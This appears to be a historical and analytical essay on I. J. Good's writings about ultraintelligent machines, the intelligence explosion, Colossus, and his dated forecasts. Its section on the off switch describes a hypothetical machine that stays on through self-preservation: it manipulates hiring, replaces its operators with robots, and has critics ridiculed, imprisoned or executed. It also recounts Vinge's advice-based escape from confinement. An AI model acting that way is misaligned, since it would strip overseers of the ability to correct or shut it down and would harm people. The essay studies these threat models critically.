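# I. J. Good's "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers" (1970) and the ultraintelligent machine

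## Who was I. J. Good, and what had he argued by 1965?

"Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers" is a thirteen-page article that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1970, in the first volume of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. He expected an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far cleverer than any human being, within a few decades, and he asked for an association to deal with the dangers. He had been writing about such machines for more than ten years. In a better-known paper of 1965, he had argued that the first one would set off an "intelligence explosion".

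Irving John Good (1916–2009), known as Jack, was born in London as Isadore Jacob Gudak and earned a doctorate in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 1941. He then joined Bletchley Park, the centre of British wartime codebreaking, where he spent two years under Alan Turing on the German navy's Enigma cipher and two more in the section that used Colossus, an electronic codebreaking machine. Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, shows that Good got his lifelong Bayesian approach to statistics from Turing. A Bayesian treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. After the war Good lectured at Manchester, returned to secret work at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, from 1948 to 1959, and in 1967 settled at what is now Virginia Tech. He said nothing in public about his work with Turing at Bletchley until 1976. The Guardian's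 2009 obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, reports that Stanley Kubrick consulted him while making *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL 9000 turns against its crew.

### The IBM lecture

In December 1958 Good gave a talk at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, which IBM printed in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Most of it concerns the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial neurons that would learn to tell shapes apart. Good was lukewarm about the results and listed the choice of a good name as the first of Rosenblatt's contributions.

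On the last page, Good supposed that someone had built a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million. Its owners could then use it to design a better one, and at that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good thought that whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. People therefore had to give them "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not say how.

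Good also worried about how quickly the change would come. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it came near a "critical size", a term familiar from nuclear fission. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore argued that researchers should keep trying to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because half-useful programs would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

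### The argument of 1965

Good based *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The paper appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, which carries a 1965 copyright, though some bibliographies list the paper as Good (1966). Its ideas are therefore two or three years older than the usual citation date.

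Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He defends this claim only briefly, in a passage on the machine's monetary value, where he is less certain that the machine would be beneficial. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He added that it might also solve the social problems it created, along with those that "microbes and men" had already created. But he wrote that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might instead do harm on the same scale, and he raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant.

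Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies a step that Good left unstated: people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine that is better than people at design can produce one better than the first. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine was the last invention people need ever make.

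He attached a condition to the last claim: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition. Chalmers ends his quotation just before it, as does the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a report discussed below. Good himself dropped it in the paper's conclusions, where he repeated that the machine would be the last invention without mentioning docility. The condition matters because it makes Good's promise depend on a problem he left open. It is also somewhat circular, since a machine that will truthfully explain how to control it is already under control in the respect that matters. Good had expected people to supply the right aim in 1959, but by 1965 he hoped that a well-disposed machine would tell them how to control it.

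Good also had to explain how engineers would get from a machine of human ability to one far beyond it. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only average human intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation, and "fairly probable" is much weaker than the "unquestionably" he had used one page earlier, although both claims rest on the same sort of assumption about how much extra intelligence a given effort produces.

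All this takes up about four of some fifty pages. The rest is a theory of the brain and of meaning, which Good developed on the assumption that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a large artificial neural network. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of the cell assembly, a group of neurons whose joint activity represents a concept. He added "subassemblies", smaller groups that stay active after the assembly has died down and help to call up the next thought. On this account, meaning saves storage. If people can put every proposition in a hundred different ways, a brain that stores the meaning and discards the wording needs a hundredth of the space for its propositions, and a ten-thousandth for the associations between pairs of them. Good concluded that a machine would need to handle meanings for the same reason, and that it could learn them much as a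 child does, through reward and punishment. The subassembly theory has no bearing on whether the explosion would happen, and later readers have largely kept the three sentences and dropped the theory.

### The step Good called unquestionable

Even if an ultraintelligent machine can design a better one, the intelligence explosion depends on how much better, which Good's definition does not specify.

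Suppose the first round of redesign adds g points of design ability, on whatever scale, and each later round adds r times the gain of the round before. The total is g + rg + r²g + …, which comes to g/(1 − r) when r is below 1 and has no limit when r is 1 or more. With a first gain of 10 points:

| r | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
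| 0.9 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | none |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | none |

In every row each machine designs a better one, as Good said, but in the top row the gains have almost stopped after ten rounds. So "could design even better machines" does not imply an explosion without a further premise about how the gains change from round to round. A constant r is a simplification. Gains can shrink towards zero and still add up without limit if they shrink slowly enough. For example, gains of g, g/2, g/3, g/4 and so on eventually exceed any total, although the first thousand add up to only about 7.5g. Even a limited total can be large. With r at 0.99 the limit is a hundred times the first gain, which might be enough to far exceed human intelligence.

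The missing premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He says it could be false if intelligence has an upper bound, if intelligence doesn't go along with skill at design, or if returns diminish, so that a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%. The top row of the table shows this last case, in which the improvements compound to about 21% in all. He also concedes that the choice of scale matters, since an argument that works on one measure of intelligence can fail on a logarithmic one.

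Chalmers still finds the thesis plausible. He says small differences between human designers seem to make large differences to what they design. In his example, the difference between Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. This shows a modest edge in ability producing a large difference in output, but it supports the thesis less than it appears to, because an intelligence explosion requires designers to produce better designers than themselves, and the computer was not a better designer than Turing.

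The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument excludes such a series, because he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That is logically correct, but the argument then depends on the premise that every generation will in fact improve by that much. Chalmers accepts this. He calls the proportionality thesis "the key issue" and regrets that none of his 26 sets of commentators concentrated on it. He also repeats a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, which defines a superteacher as one who surpasses all existing teachers. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train still better ones, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, probably because a teacher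 who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because the pupils' brains set a limit anyway. A machine that can rebuild its own hardware may avoid the limit set by brains, but Good did not address whether improving a machine would proportionally improve the machines it designs.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that many people have questioned "Good's unquestionable", and reframes the issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a mind gets from putting its improvements back into itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. It would die away if k was below 1 and grow if k was above 1. The pile ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every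 two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, and the pile needed them to keep k above 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but the pile does show the importance of time, which the table leaves out by counting only rounds. Equal gains at one round a year are ordinary steady progress, even though they have no limit. But if each machine also works twice as fast as the one before, and the first round takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so that infinitely many rounds fit within four years. Chalmers treats this "speed explosion" as a separate idea that combines well with Good's, and notes that physics would cut it short.

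Nobody has measured the equivalent of k for minds, but Yudkowsky sketches what different values would mean. A value well below 1 would produce an "intelligence fizzle". If returns grow only as the logarithm of effort, a machine that invests a million units of work in itself gains about 14, and reinvesting those 14 adds roughly a hundred-thousandth of a unit more. A value slightly above 1 would produce an "intelligence combustion", in which machines gradually speed up economic growth and no single machine matters much beside a world economy of billions of people. That case shows a weakness in Good's definition. His machine surpasses any one man, but whole industries build computers, so a designer better than every individual engineer may still contribute only a small part of the total work.

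A value far above 1 would produce the explosion, the outcome Yudkowsky defends. His main evidence is that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each advance in the brains of human ancestors, and that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, as a machine could. He admits that his summary of the evolutionary record is "incredibly oversimplified". Even the full record covers brains only up to the human level, while Good's argument depends on the returns holding up beyond it.

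## What does the 1970 article say about the past and future of computers?

In 1965 Good had gone almost directly to the machine that would set off an intelligence explosion, but in the abstract of the 1970 article he says that he briefly reviews the prehistory and history of computers and programs and uses them as a basis for prediction. Besides the thirteen generations and the ultraintelligent machine, for which he refers to an argument he had already published, he mentions a proposal for "press-button peace" and briefly discusses many future uses of computers.

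The full text is behind the publisher's paywall, so public knowledge of the article comes from this abstract, a few extracts that later writers quoted, and one historian's memory. In 1972, Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle who took up the history of computing, quoted part of the article's list of computers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quoted three passages about ultraintelligent machines. The abstract is the only public source for what the article says about press-button peace and the applications.

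### Thirteen generations

The computer industry of the 1960s usually counted three generations of computers, based on their components, which were vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Good counted eight by 1970. The entries that Randell quoted are short technical descriptions of particular machines, with a date and the names of the people responsible. One is MADM, a computer at Manchester University that Good dated to 1950. It stored data on cathode-ray tubes and a magnetic drum, and Good listed himself among the early influences on it.

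One can forecast from a list like this by putting the past stages in order, finding what changes from each to the next, and assuming that the change will continue. But numbering the stages doesn't show how fast they come. If 1970 belongs to the eighth generation, we can assume for illustration that each of the remaining five takes as long as the earlier ones did on average. If the count starts with a machine of 1943, the first seven steps took 27 years, and the thirteenth generation arrives around 1989. If it starts with the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer Charles Babbage was working on in 1837, those steps took 133 years, and the thirteenth generation arrives around 2065. These starting points are only illustrations, but they show that the forecast can shift by three-quarters of a century depending on what a historian calls the first computer. Good seems not to have taken his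 date from the list, since in the abstract he attributes the "few decades" to his earlier argument, so the generations give at most an order of events.

A list of past stages also gives no reason to expect a particular next one. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes because they were smaller, cooler and more reliable. A forecaster who knew this could reasonably have expected something smaller still, but would have been reasoning from the engineering rather than from the numbering of the stages.

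The only description of Good's late generations comes from Paul Ceruzzi, a historian of computing at the Smithsonian Institution who read the article a year or two after it appeared. On a mailing list for historians, Ceruzzi (2022) recalled that the generations led up to a computer that would spontaneously say "Cogito ergo sum", Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Shortly afterwards it would say "I am that I am", God's answer when Moses asks his name in Exodus. Ceruzzi was writing from memory some fifty years later, so the wording of these remarks and their place in the series are uncertain. The remarks may also have been partly a joke.

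If Ceruzzi remembered correctly, though, Good changed his criterion partway through the series. He identified past computers by their tubes, stores and pulse rates, and at least one future computer by a statement it would make about itself. No hardware trend leads from the first kind of description to the second. The statement alone would also be poor evidence, since a programmer could have made any computer of 1970 print "Cogito ergo sum". The computer would have to produce it "spontaneously", and Ceruzzi does not report how Good would have recognised spontaneity in a machine.

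### The secret machine in the list

One of Good's past entries interested historians far more than his future ones. It describes a British "cryptanalytic" machine, meaning one for breaking codes, and gives its status as "classified". The machine dated from 1943 and was electronic. It read punched paper tape, and printed its results on a typewriter. Its users set the program with plugs and switches, and it calculated Boolean functions, which combine true-or-false values by rules such as "and" and "or", of up to about 100 symbols. Good gave it about 1,000 gas-filled tubes and a pulse rate of 10⁵, or 100,000 a second. (Some digital copies of the passage have lost the superscript and read "105".)

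The machine was Colossus, though Good did not name it or mention Bletchley Park. He credited himself, the mathematician Max Newman, Donald Michie (later a leading British AI researcher), and a telephone engineer he called "M. Flowers", whose initials were actually T. H. Good wrote that Newman had drawn inspiration from Turing's 1936 paper, which described an abstract machine that could carry out any calculation. He traced a "causal chain" from that paper through the codebreaking machine and MADM to Atlas, a giant British computer of 1964. He added that the main influence had come instead from the plans for the computer that John von Neumann was building at Princeton.

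Randell needed this kind of information in about 1971, when he was collecting documents for a book on the origins of digital computers. Randell (2012) recalls in *A Turing Enigma* that a colleague asked why Turing was missing. He began with a claim by Lord Halsbury, who had run the government body that financed several early British computers. Halsbury had written that a wartime meeting between Turing and von Neumann was one of the most important events in the development of the computer, but he could not remember where he had heard this. Other leads also failed. Then Michie replied that Turing and others had been thoroughly familiar with high-speed electronic computers during the war, years before ENIAC, the American machine that most people regarded as the first. Michie could say little more, because he had asked the Cabinet Office in the summer of 1970 to release some of the information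 and the security authorities had refused.

Randell thinks Michie also told him about Good's article. In his reply to Ceruzzi, he wrote that he was certain the *International Journal of Environmental Studies* "was not on my personal browsing list". The entry gave him a specification and names. According to the BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* (2013), he sought out the people named and wrote to them. Several replied very guardedly. Flowers confirmed that the machines were electronic and digital, with wired programs, and that they were still top secret.

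Randell sent a confidential draft to everyone he had quoted, and Michie responded with the name "Colossi" and much more detail. The first Colossus had gone into service in December 1943, and Bletchley Park had about ten by the end of the war. Michie corrected Good's pulse rate to 5,000 a second, a twentieth of the figure Good had published. The British government gave the same rate, along with 1,500 tubes, in a 1975 official statement that Randell (1980) summarises in *The COLOSSUS*. Good may have confused the pulse rate with the amount of data the machine could handle. By Michie's account, the second version processed the equivalent of 25,000 characters a second, or 125,000 tape positions at five positions per character.

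### What Randell published and how the government answered

Randell (1972), in *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers*, reprinted Good's entry and considered it alongside the letters. He concluded that Newman's group had a working electronic digital computer in 1943, the year work on ENIAC started and two to three years before ENIAC ran. Colossus could count but do little other arithmetic, and it did not store its program in memory as modern computers do. Randell therefore classed it as a special-purpose machine with a rudimentary form of programming. But he described Good's list as one of general-purpose computers, and by that standard Colossus did not belong on it, which again shows how much the count of generations depended on Good's choices.

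The paper also contains a letter from Good. He wrote that "we" had designed two very large machines in Britain, built between 1941 and 1943. The first was mainly electromagnetic, and Turing was one of the main people behind it. The second was much more electronic and much less specialised. Part of the story of Good's work with Turing was therefore in print under his own name in 1972, four years before he is usually said to have broken his silence about it.

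Randell had his informants' permission to quote them, but he told Computer Weekly, in *One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine*, that he was sure they "didn't have the right to say what they said", and that he knew the government would not have wanted the paper published. He had also written to the prime minister, Edward Heath, urging him to declassify the wartime computers. Heath refused in January 1972, replying that the operation "still has important current implications". He promised that officials would commission a detailed history, but it too would be secret. Don Horwood, one of the Colossus engineers, compiled it. Heath's letter was still useful to historians. For several years, Randell (1997) notes in *The Development of Computers and their History*, he believed it was the only unclassified official document admitting that Britain had developed an electronic computer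 during the war.

The matter had reached the Cabinet Office before Randell took it up. The National Archives' *Colossus computer* record is part of a Cabinet Office file on releasing information about early wartime computers. The file runs from July 1970 to March 1976, so it begins in the same summer as Michie's request. Nothing in the record connects the file with Good's article.

Official policy changed after 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham's book *The Ultra Secret* told the public about the intelligence that came from Bletchley Park. Randell applied again that November, this time to a senior Cabinet Office official. In October 1975 the government released photographs of Colossus and a short explanation, and allowed Randell to interview its designers. He presented the results in June 1976 at a conference in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the audience included John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's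 inventors. Before the talk, officials had made Randell remove any explicit statement that the machines were for codebreaking, although Good's 1970 article had already disclosed this with the word "cryptanalytic".

### Was Good first?

Ceruzzi calls the 1970 article the first public discussion of Colossus. Randell replied that he had found three brief earlier mentions in print, none of which used the name. In his 1972 paper, Randell reports at least three published references, but one of the three he quotes is Good's, which leaves two earlier ones. In 1966 the American computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in *Scientific American* that a British group had an electronic computer working on a wartime assignment as early as 1943. In 1968 Michie wrote that he had belonged to Newman's group at Bletchley, which worked on prototypes of the electronic digital computer, and that he had often met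 Turing there. Yet Randell also told *Computer Weekly* that the 1970 article was, as far as he knew, the first public revelation of Colossus.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a "discussion" or a "revelation". McCarthy disclosed that the machine existed, and Michie disclosed where he had worked and with whom. Good was the first of the three to describe the machine, and Randell pointed out in 1972 that his entry contains far more detail than the other two. If a discussion requires people asking questions and getting answers, the first one came later still. *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project* (Williams, 2018) applies its title to an evening session at Los Alamos, where Randell and the Colossus engineer Allen Coombs took questions for several hours, with Randell occasionally reminding Coombs of the Official Secrets Act. Good's article is best described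 as the first published technical description of Colossus, although the pulse rate it gives is wrong by a factor of twenty.

### Press-button peace and the applications

The name "press-button peace" presumably reverses "push-button war", a Cold War phrase for a nuclear war that someone could start from a control panel. In the abstract, Good says only that the proposal is based on "computerized international cooperation". He does not explain what the computers would do or why governments would go along with them. He "mentions" the proposal, as he does his already published argument about the ultraintelligent machine, so the idea may not have been new in 1970, or even his own.

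Good describes the future applications as numerous and his discussion of them as brief. He calls some of them "natural extrapolations from what has already begun", which implies that others are not. His historical method is better supported for these extrapolations than for the five missing generations, because someone predicting that an existing use of computers will spread can point to the people already paying for it, whereas the missing generations had no examples in 1970.

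## What does the 1970 article add about the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine?

In 1965, Good addressed control only in the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In the 1970 article, he described how control could fail. Muehlhauser's timeline lists ideas about catastrophic risk from AI under the year they were new. Under 1970, he credits Good with proposing an association to study the matter, recognizing that switching off the power may not work, and raising the possibility that a world run by machines would be pointless.

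### A small chance of an enormous effect

Good did not want the case for discussion to depend on his forecast. Even if there was only a small chance of the machine arriving soon, he argued, the repercussions would be "so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to consider it. (Muehlhauser supplied the word "soon" himself, in square brackets.)

This is expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Good gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose safeguards take ten years to work out. Starting in 1980 instead of 1970 would then delay them from 1980 to 1990, which does harm only if the machine arrives in the 1980s. Suppose the chance of that is 2%, a disaster would cause a loss of $1 trillion, and safeguards would lower the chance of disaster by five percentage points. Starting early is then worth 0.02 × 0.05 × $1 trillion, or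 $1 billion. If ten years of discussion cost $10 million, the benefit is a hundred times the cost.

The small probability in this sum is the chance that the machine comes early. Good expected it within a few decades anyway. He left out the five percentage points, which stand for the difference discussion would make to how the machine turned out. If discussion made no difference, it would be pointless, however likely the machine and however large the loss. Good therefore also had to assume that people in the 1970s could work out safeguards for a machine nobody knew how to build.

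One can also argue this way about almost anything by making the stakes large enough. In 1965 Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", or £10¹⁷, so anything that raised the chance of getting a beneficial machine by one in a billion would be worth £100 million, and by one in a trillion, £100,000. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart, yet the decision depends on which is right. One can just as easily invent a small probability on the other side, for example that public discussion would alert some government to the machine's value and cause it to be built sooner.

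In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) raises a related doubt about later warnings of this kind, questioning whether people are good at estimating and handling huge events of very low probability. He says history suggests they are not, since they cannot deal even with far likelier catastrophes such as global warming. His example partly undermines his argument, because the fact that people neglect a probable danger is no reason to think they would exaggerate an improbable one. But his doubt about the estimates applies fully to the 2% above.

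Good could reply that he was asking for very little. The novelist Samuel Butler, whose 1863 essay opens Muehlhauser's timeline, wanted people to destroy every machine. That would have destroyed most of the economy, and nobody could justify it without a fairly reliable estimate of the danger. An association that meets and publishes papers costs almost nothing, and one of its first jobs would be to find out whether the probability is nearer one in fifty or one in a billion. Good had also described a way the danger could come about, which gave other specialists something to examine that most invented catastrophes don't provide. The reply is a convincing case for discussing the danger, but it gets weaker as the proposed safeguards become more expensive.

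### Why the off switch might not help

In a 1951 passage that Wilks quotes, Turing supposed for the sake of argument that people might keep machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that even so "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". In another text from that year, which Muehlhauser quotes, he thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He did not explain in either passage how a machine would stop a person from switching it off.

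Good suggested that the machine could recommend who should operate it and advise paying them well. It could choose older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace the operators with robots to make sure that nobody switched it off. Next it could arrange for people to ridicule its opponents as "Ludditeniks", after the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Later it could have these opponents imprisoned or executed "if necessary".

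In this story the machine never interferes with the switch itself. A switch is useful only if somebody is willing to use it, and the machine works on the people. Each step requires more power than the one before:

| Step | What the machine needs |
|---|---|
| Recommends its operators and their pay | Employers who usually take its advice |
| Selects older men | A say in hiring, and some understanding of what people worry about |
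| Replaces the operators with robots | Capable robots, and authority over its own premises |
| Has its critics ridiculed | Influence over the press or public opinion |
| Has them imprisoned or executed | Control over courts and police |

The third row is the weak point, because Good did not explain how the machine acquires the authority to dismiss its staff. Until then it only gives advice, which people can refuse. A cautious employer could rule that the machine has no say in who operates it.

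Someone would have to keep to that rule while the machine's other advice was making money or winning wars. Muehlhauser quotes a 1966 argument by Cade that supports Good here. Cade argued that a government would get worse decisions from its machine if it restricted what the machine may know, and would in effect hand over control if it didn't. He thought nations would have to accept "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by nations that already had them. If so, the machine's owners would give it more and more authority for their own reasons, without it needing to seize any.

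Good had earlier seen the machine's advice as a benefit. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the filmmaker James Barrat's book on the dangers of AI, quotes a chapter Good wrote in 1962, in which he expected intelligent machines to make "useful political and economic suggestions". He thought they would need to do this to make up for the problems they caused, such as overpopulation once disease was gone and unemployment once simple robots did the work. By 1970 he had seen that a machine people trusted for advice about unemployment could also advise them about its own staff.

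The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar argument in 1993, which Muehlhauser also quotes. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge wrote that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. Good's machine doesn't need to think that fast, because hiring, retirement and changes in public opinion take years. It only has to understand institutions better than the people in them do.

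Good concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation" where they can, as they should with politicians. He meant whatever a machine is in effect trying to achieve, and his quotation marks show that he was not attributing feelings to it. Watching its actions would not be enough, because the early steps toward becoming impossible to switch off look innocent. A machine with that goal would recommend experienced, well-paid operators, but so would a machine whose goal was to be well run, and an observer could not tell them apart.

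The comparison with politicians is helpful up to a point. Voters can't see a politician's motives either, but they can compare promises with conduct, listen to rivals and journalists, and vote the politician out. Good's machine gets rid of these checks by replacing the people who could remove it and silencing its critics. Watching would therefore have to start before the machine had much influence, and the watchers could not be people it had chosen. Voters also have some idea of what politicians are likely to want, because politicians are human. Nobody had comparable experience with machines, which may be why Good added "if possible".

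Good did not explain why the machine would object to someone switching it off. One possible reason is that a machine cannot pursue its aim while it is off, so almost any lasting aim gives it a reason to stay on. A machine that aims to make the trains run on time would have this reason even if it had no fear of death. But this explanation fails for a machine whose aim ends with a short task, or whose designers have managed to make it want operators to be able to stop it. Good's story is therefore a warning about machines with certain aims, and it leaves open how hard it would be to build one without them.

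Wilks raises this question against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that such machines could wipe out humanity, and complains that Bostrom never explains where a machine's hostile values would come from. People have generally revered whatever they believed had created them, he says, so a superintelligent machine might revere humanity. This is no better supported than the opposite assumption, and Good's story doesn't require hostility. His machine treats its operators generously and harms its opponents only when milder methods fail. A machine devoted to humanity might also harm people who opposed it. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline, machines built to serve people and guard them from harm end up interfering in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists. Williamson's plot is consistent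 and shows a gap in Good's 1959 advice to give machines the aim of serving human beings, although fiction is not evidence of what machines will do.

### The zombie world

Good also asked how bad it would be if machines took over and people eventually died out. He wrote that the machines' society would continue "in a complex and interesting manner", but that it would apparently be pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest. If machines cannot be conscious, there would be "only a zombie world", with intelligent behaviour but no experience.

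Good compared a zombie society with the many human societies in which most people have lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. He thought those human societies had negative utility, meaning that the bad in people's lives outweighed the good. A zombie society would have zero utility, so he called it "preferable".

If 95 people in a society of 100 have a welfare of −2 and the other five have +10, the total is −140, so a zombie world at zero is better. If the 95 had a welfare of +1 instead, the total would be +145, and the zombie world would be much worse. Good's argument therefore supports preferring a zombie world only to a wretched society. It gives no reason to prefer one to a society in which life is good on the whole, or to accept human extinction in general.

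Even the limited conclusion depends on several choices. Good has to use total welfare rather than average welfare, because a world with no conscious members has a total of zero but no average. He also needs a zero point on the scale, where a life is neither good nor bad, and he didn't say how to find it. Most people in miserable conditions try to stay alive, which is some evidence that they don't put their own lives below zero, although fear of death or duty to their children might also explain it.

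Good limited the judgement to a society "while in the condition described", which matters because societies change. Suppose the first society above lasts a hundred years and then becomes the second for a thousand. The yearly totals add up to −14,000 for the bad century and +145,000 for the good millennium. Machines that replaced people during the bad century would spare them the −14,000 but deprive them of the +145,000, which is about ten times as large. The comparison also leaves out whatever people suffer on the way to extinction, including the imprisonments and executions in Good's story.

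Good's conclusion depends on whether machines can be conscious, which he did not try to settle. If they can, their society would have a utility of its own, which could be far above or below that of any human society, depending on how the machines lived. Good worried that machines without consciousness might do very interesting things that nobody would experience. Muehlhauser classifies the passage under "pointless" pursuit of goals by a superintelligence, which suggests a different, later worry about a machine that fills the world with something worthless, such as paperclips.

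The passage also affects Good's argument from small probabilities, which requires an estimate of the loss if things go wrong. If a zombie world is worth zero, the loss is whatever human society would otherwise have been worth. By his reasoning, a reader who expects the human future to resemble the worst of the past would have little reason to want safeguards.

### An association, and Good's later views

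Good wanted the safeguards "thoroughly discussed" by 1980. He wrote that this was his main reason for raising the subject, and he called for an association to consider it. The abstract goes slightly further and has the association "dealing with the dangers". A learned society could consider the dangers, but dealing with them would require money and some power over the people building the machines. Neither the abstract nor the extract specifies the association's members or powers.

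The proposal reverses the order in the 1965 proviso, where people would build the machine and then learn from it how to control it. In 1970 Good wanted people to do the work first, within ten years, while he expected the machine to take a few decades. He could hardly have relied on the machine's advice after the off-switch story, in which the machine escapes control by giving advice.

Yet by 1982 Good was again considering building the machine before settling the ethics. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that after 2,500 years philosophers were "nowhere near" solving their problems, and he asked whether people had to solve them before they could design an ethical machine. He thought that building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it was an approach that "cannot be ruled out". His worry about philosophy was reasonable, because designers who waited for agreement on ethics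 might wait forever, and somebody less patient would probably build the machine.

A machine could work out the right answer in ethics without caring about it or reporting it truthfully. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, supports the first half of Good's idea, writing that a superintelligence could easily surpass people at ethics to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. But he leaves part of the work to the designers. At the least, they would have to build a machine that answers honestly and waits for people to decide what to do with the answer. They would also need a way to check arguments they might be unable to follow. The 1982 suggestion could spare people from solving all of ethics in advance, but they would still have to solve the problem of "motivation" that Good raised in 1970.

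Good's last known statement on the subject is much darker. It appears in a short third-person biography he submitted when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. According to Barrat, nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, but Good's assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave Barrat a copy. In it, Good recalled opening his 1965 paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that those were his words during the Cold War, and that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'"

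If one swaps the words literally, the sentence means that people will die out only if someone builds the machine early, which is surely not what Good meant. He was clearer in the next lines, where he wrote that because of international competition "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and compared people to lemmings. He added that man would probably build the "deus ex machina", the god from the machine, in his own image.

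Barrat had counted Good among the optimists and calls this a U-turn. That fairly describes the one sentence Good revised, but he had mentioned the extermination of the human race in 1959 and described machines executing their opponents in 1970. His view of what people could do about the danger changed more. An association makes sense only if the people building the machines can agree to use its safeguards. In 1970 Good thought computers might help governments cooperate, and he mentioned a plan for peace on that basis. By 1998 he expected governments to compete over the machines themselves, much as Cade had in 1966. A country that fears a rival will build them first has a strong reason to skip any safeguard that slows it down.

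## How do Good's expectations compare with what happened?

Good put dates on several of his forecasts, which makes them easy to check. In the abstract of the 1970 article, he expected an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades". Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, reports that Good gave a more exact date in the article itself, "c. 1994 ± 10". Muehlhauser also collected Good's earlier dates.

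### The dates

| Year | What Good expected | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain", if anyone built one within 100 years | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (1972 to 1989) | Nothing that fits before the 2020s |
| 1962 | Machines designing better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 | Did not happen |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By the end of the twentieth century | Did not happen |
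| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004, centred on 1994 | Did not happen |

The 1959 forecast is the hardest to judge, because Good did not say what would count as a brain. Expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field, were among the most successful AI products of the 1980s. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. R1 was useful but hardly a brain. The language models of the 2020s fit the description better, and they arrived more than thirty years after Good's range ended.

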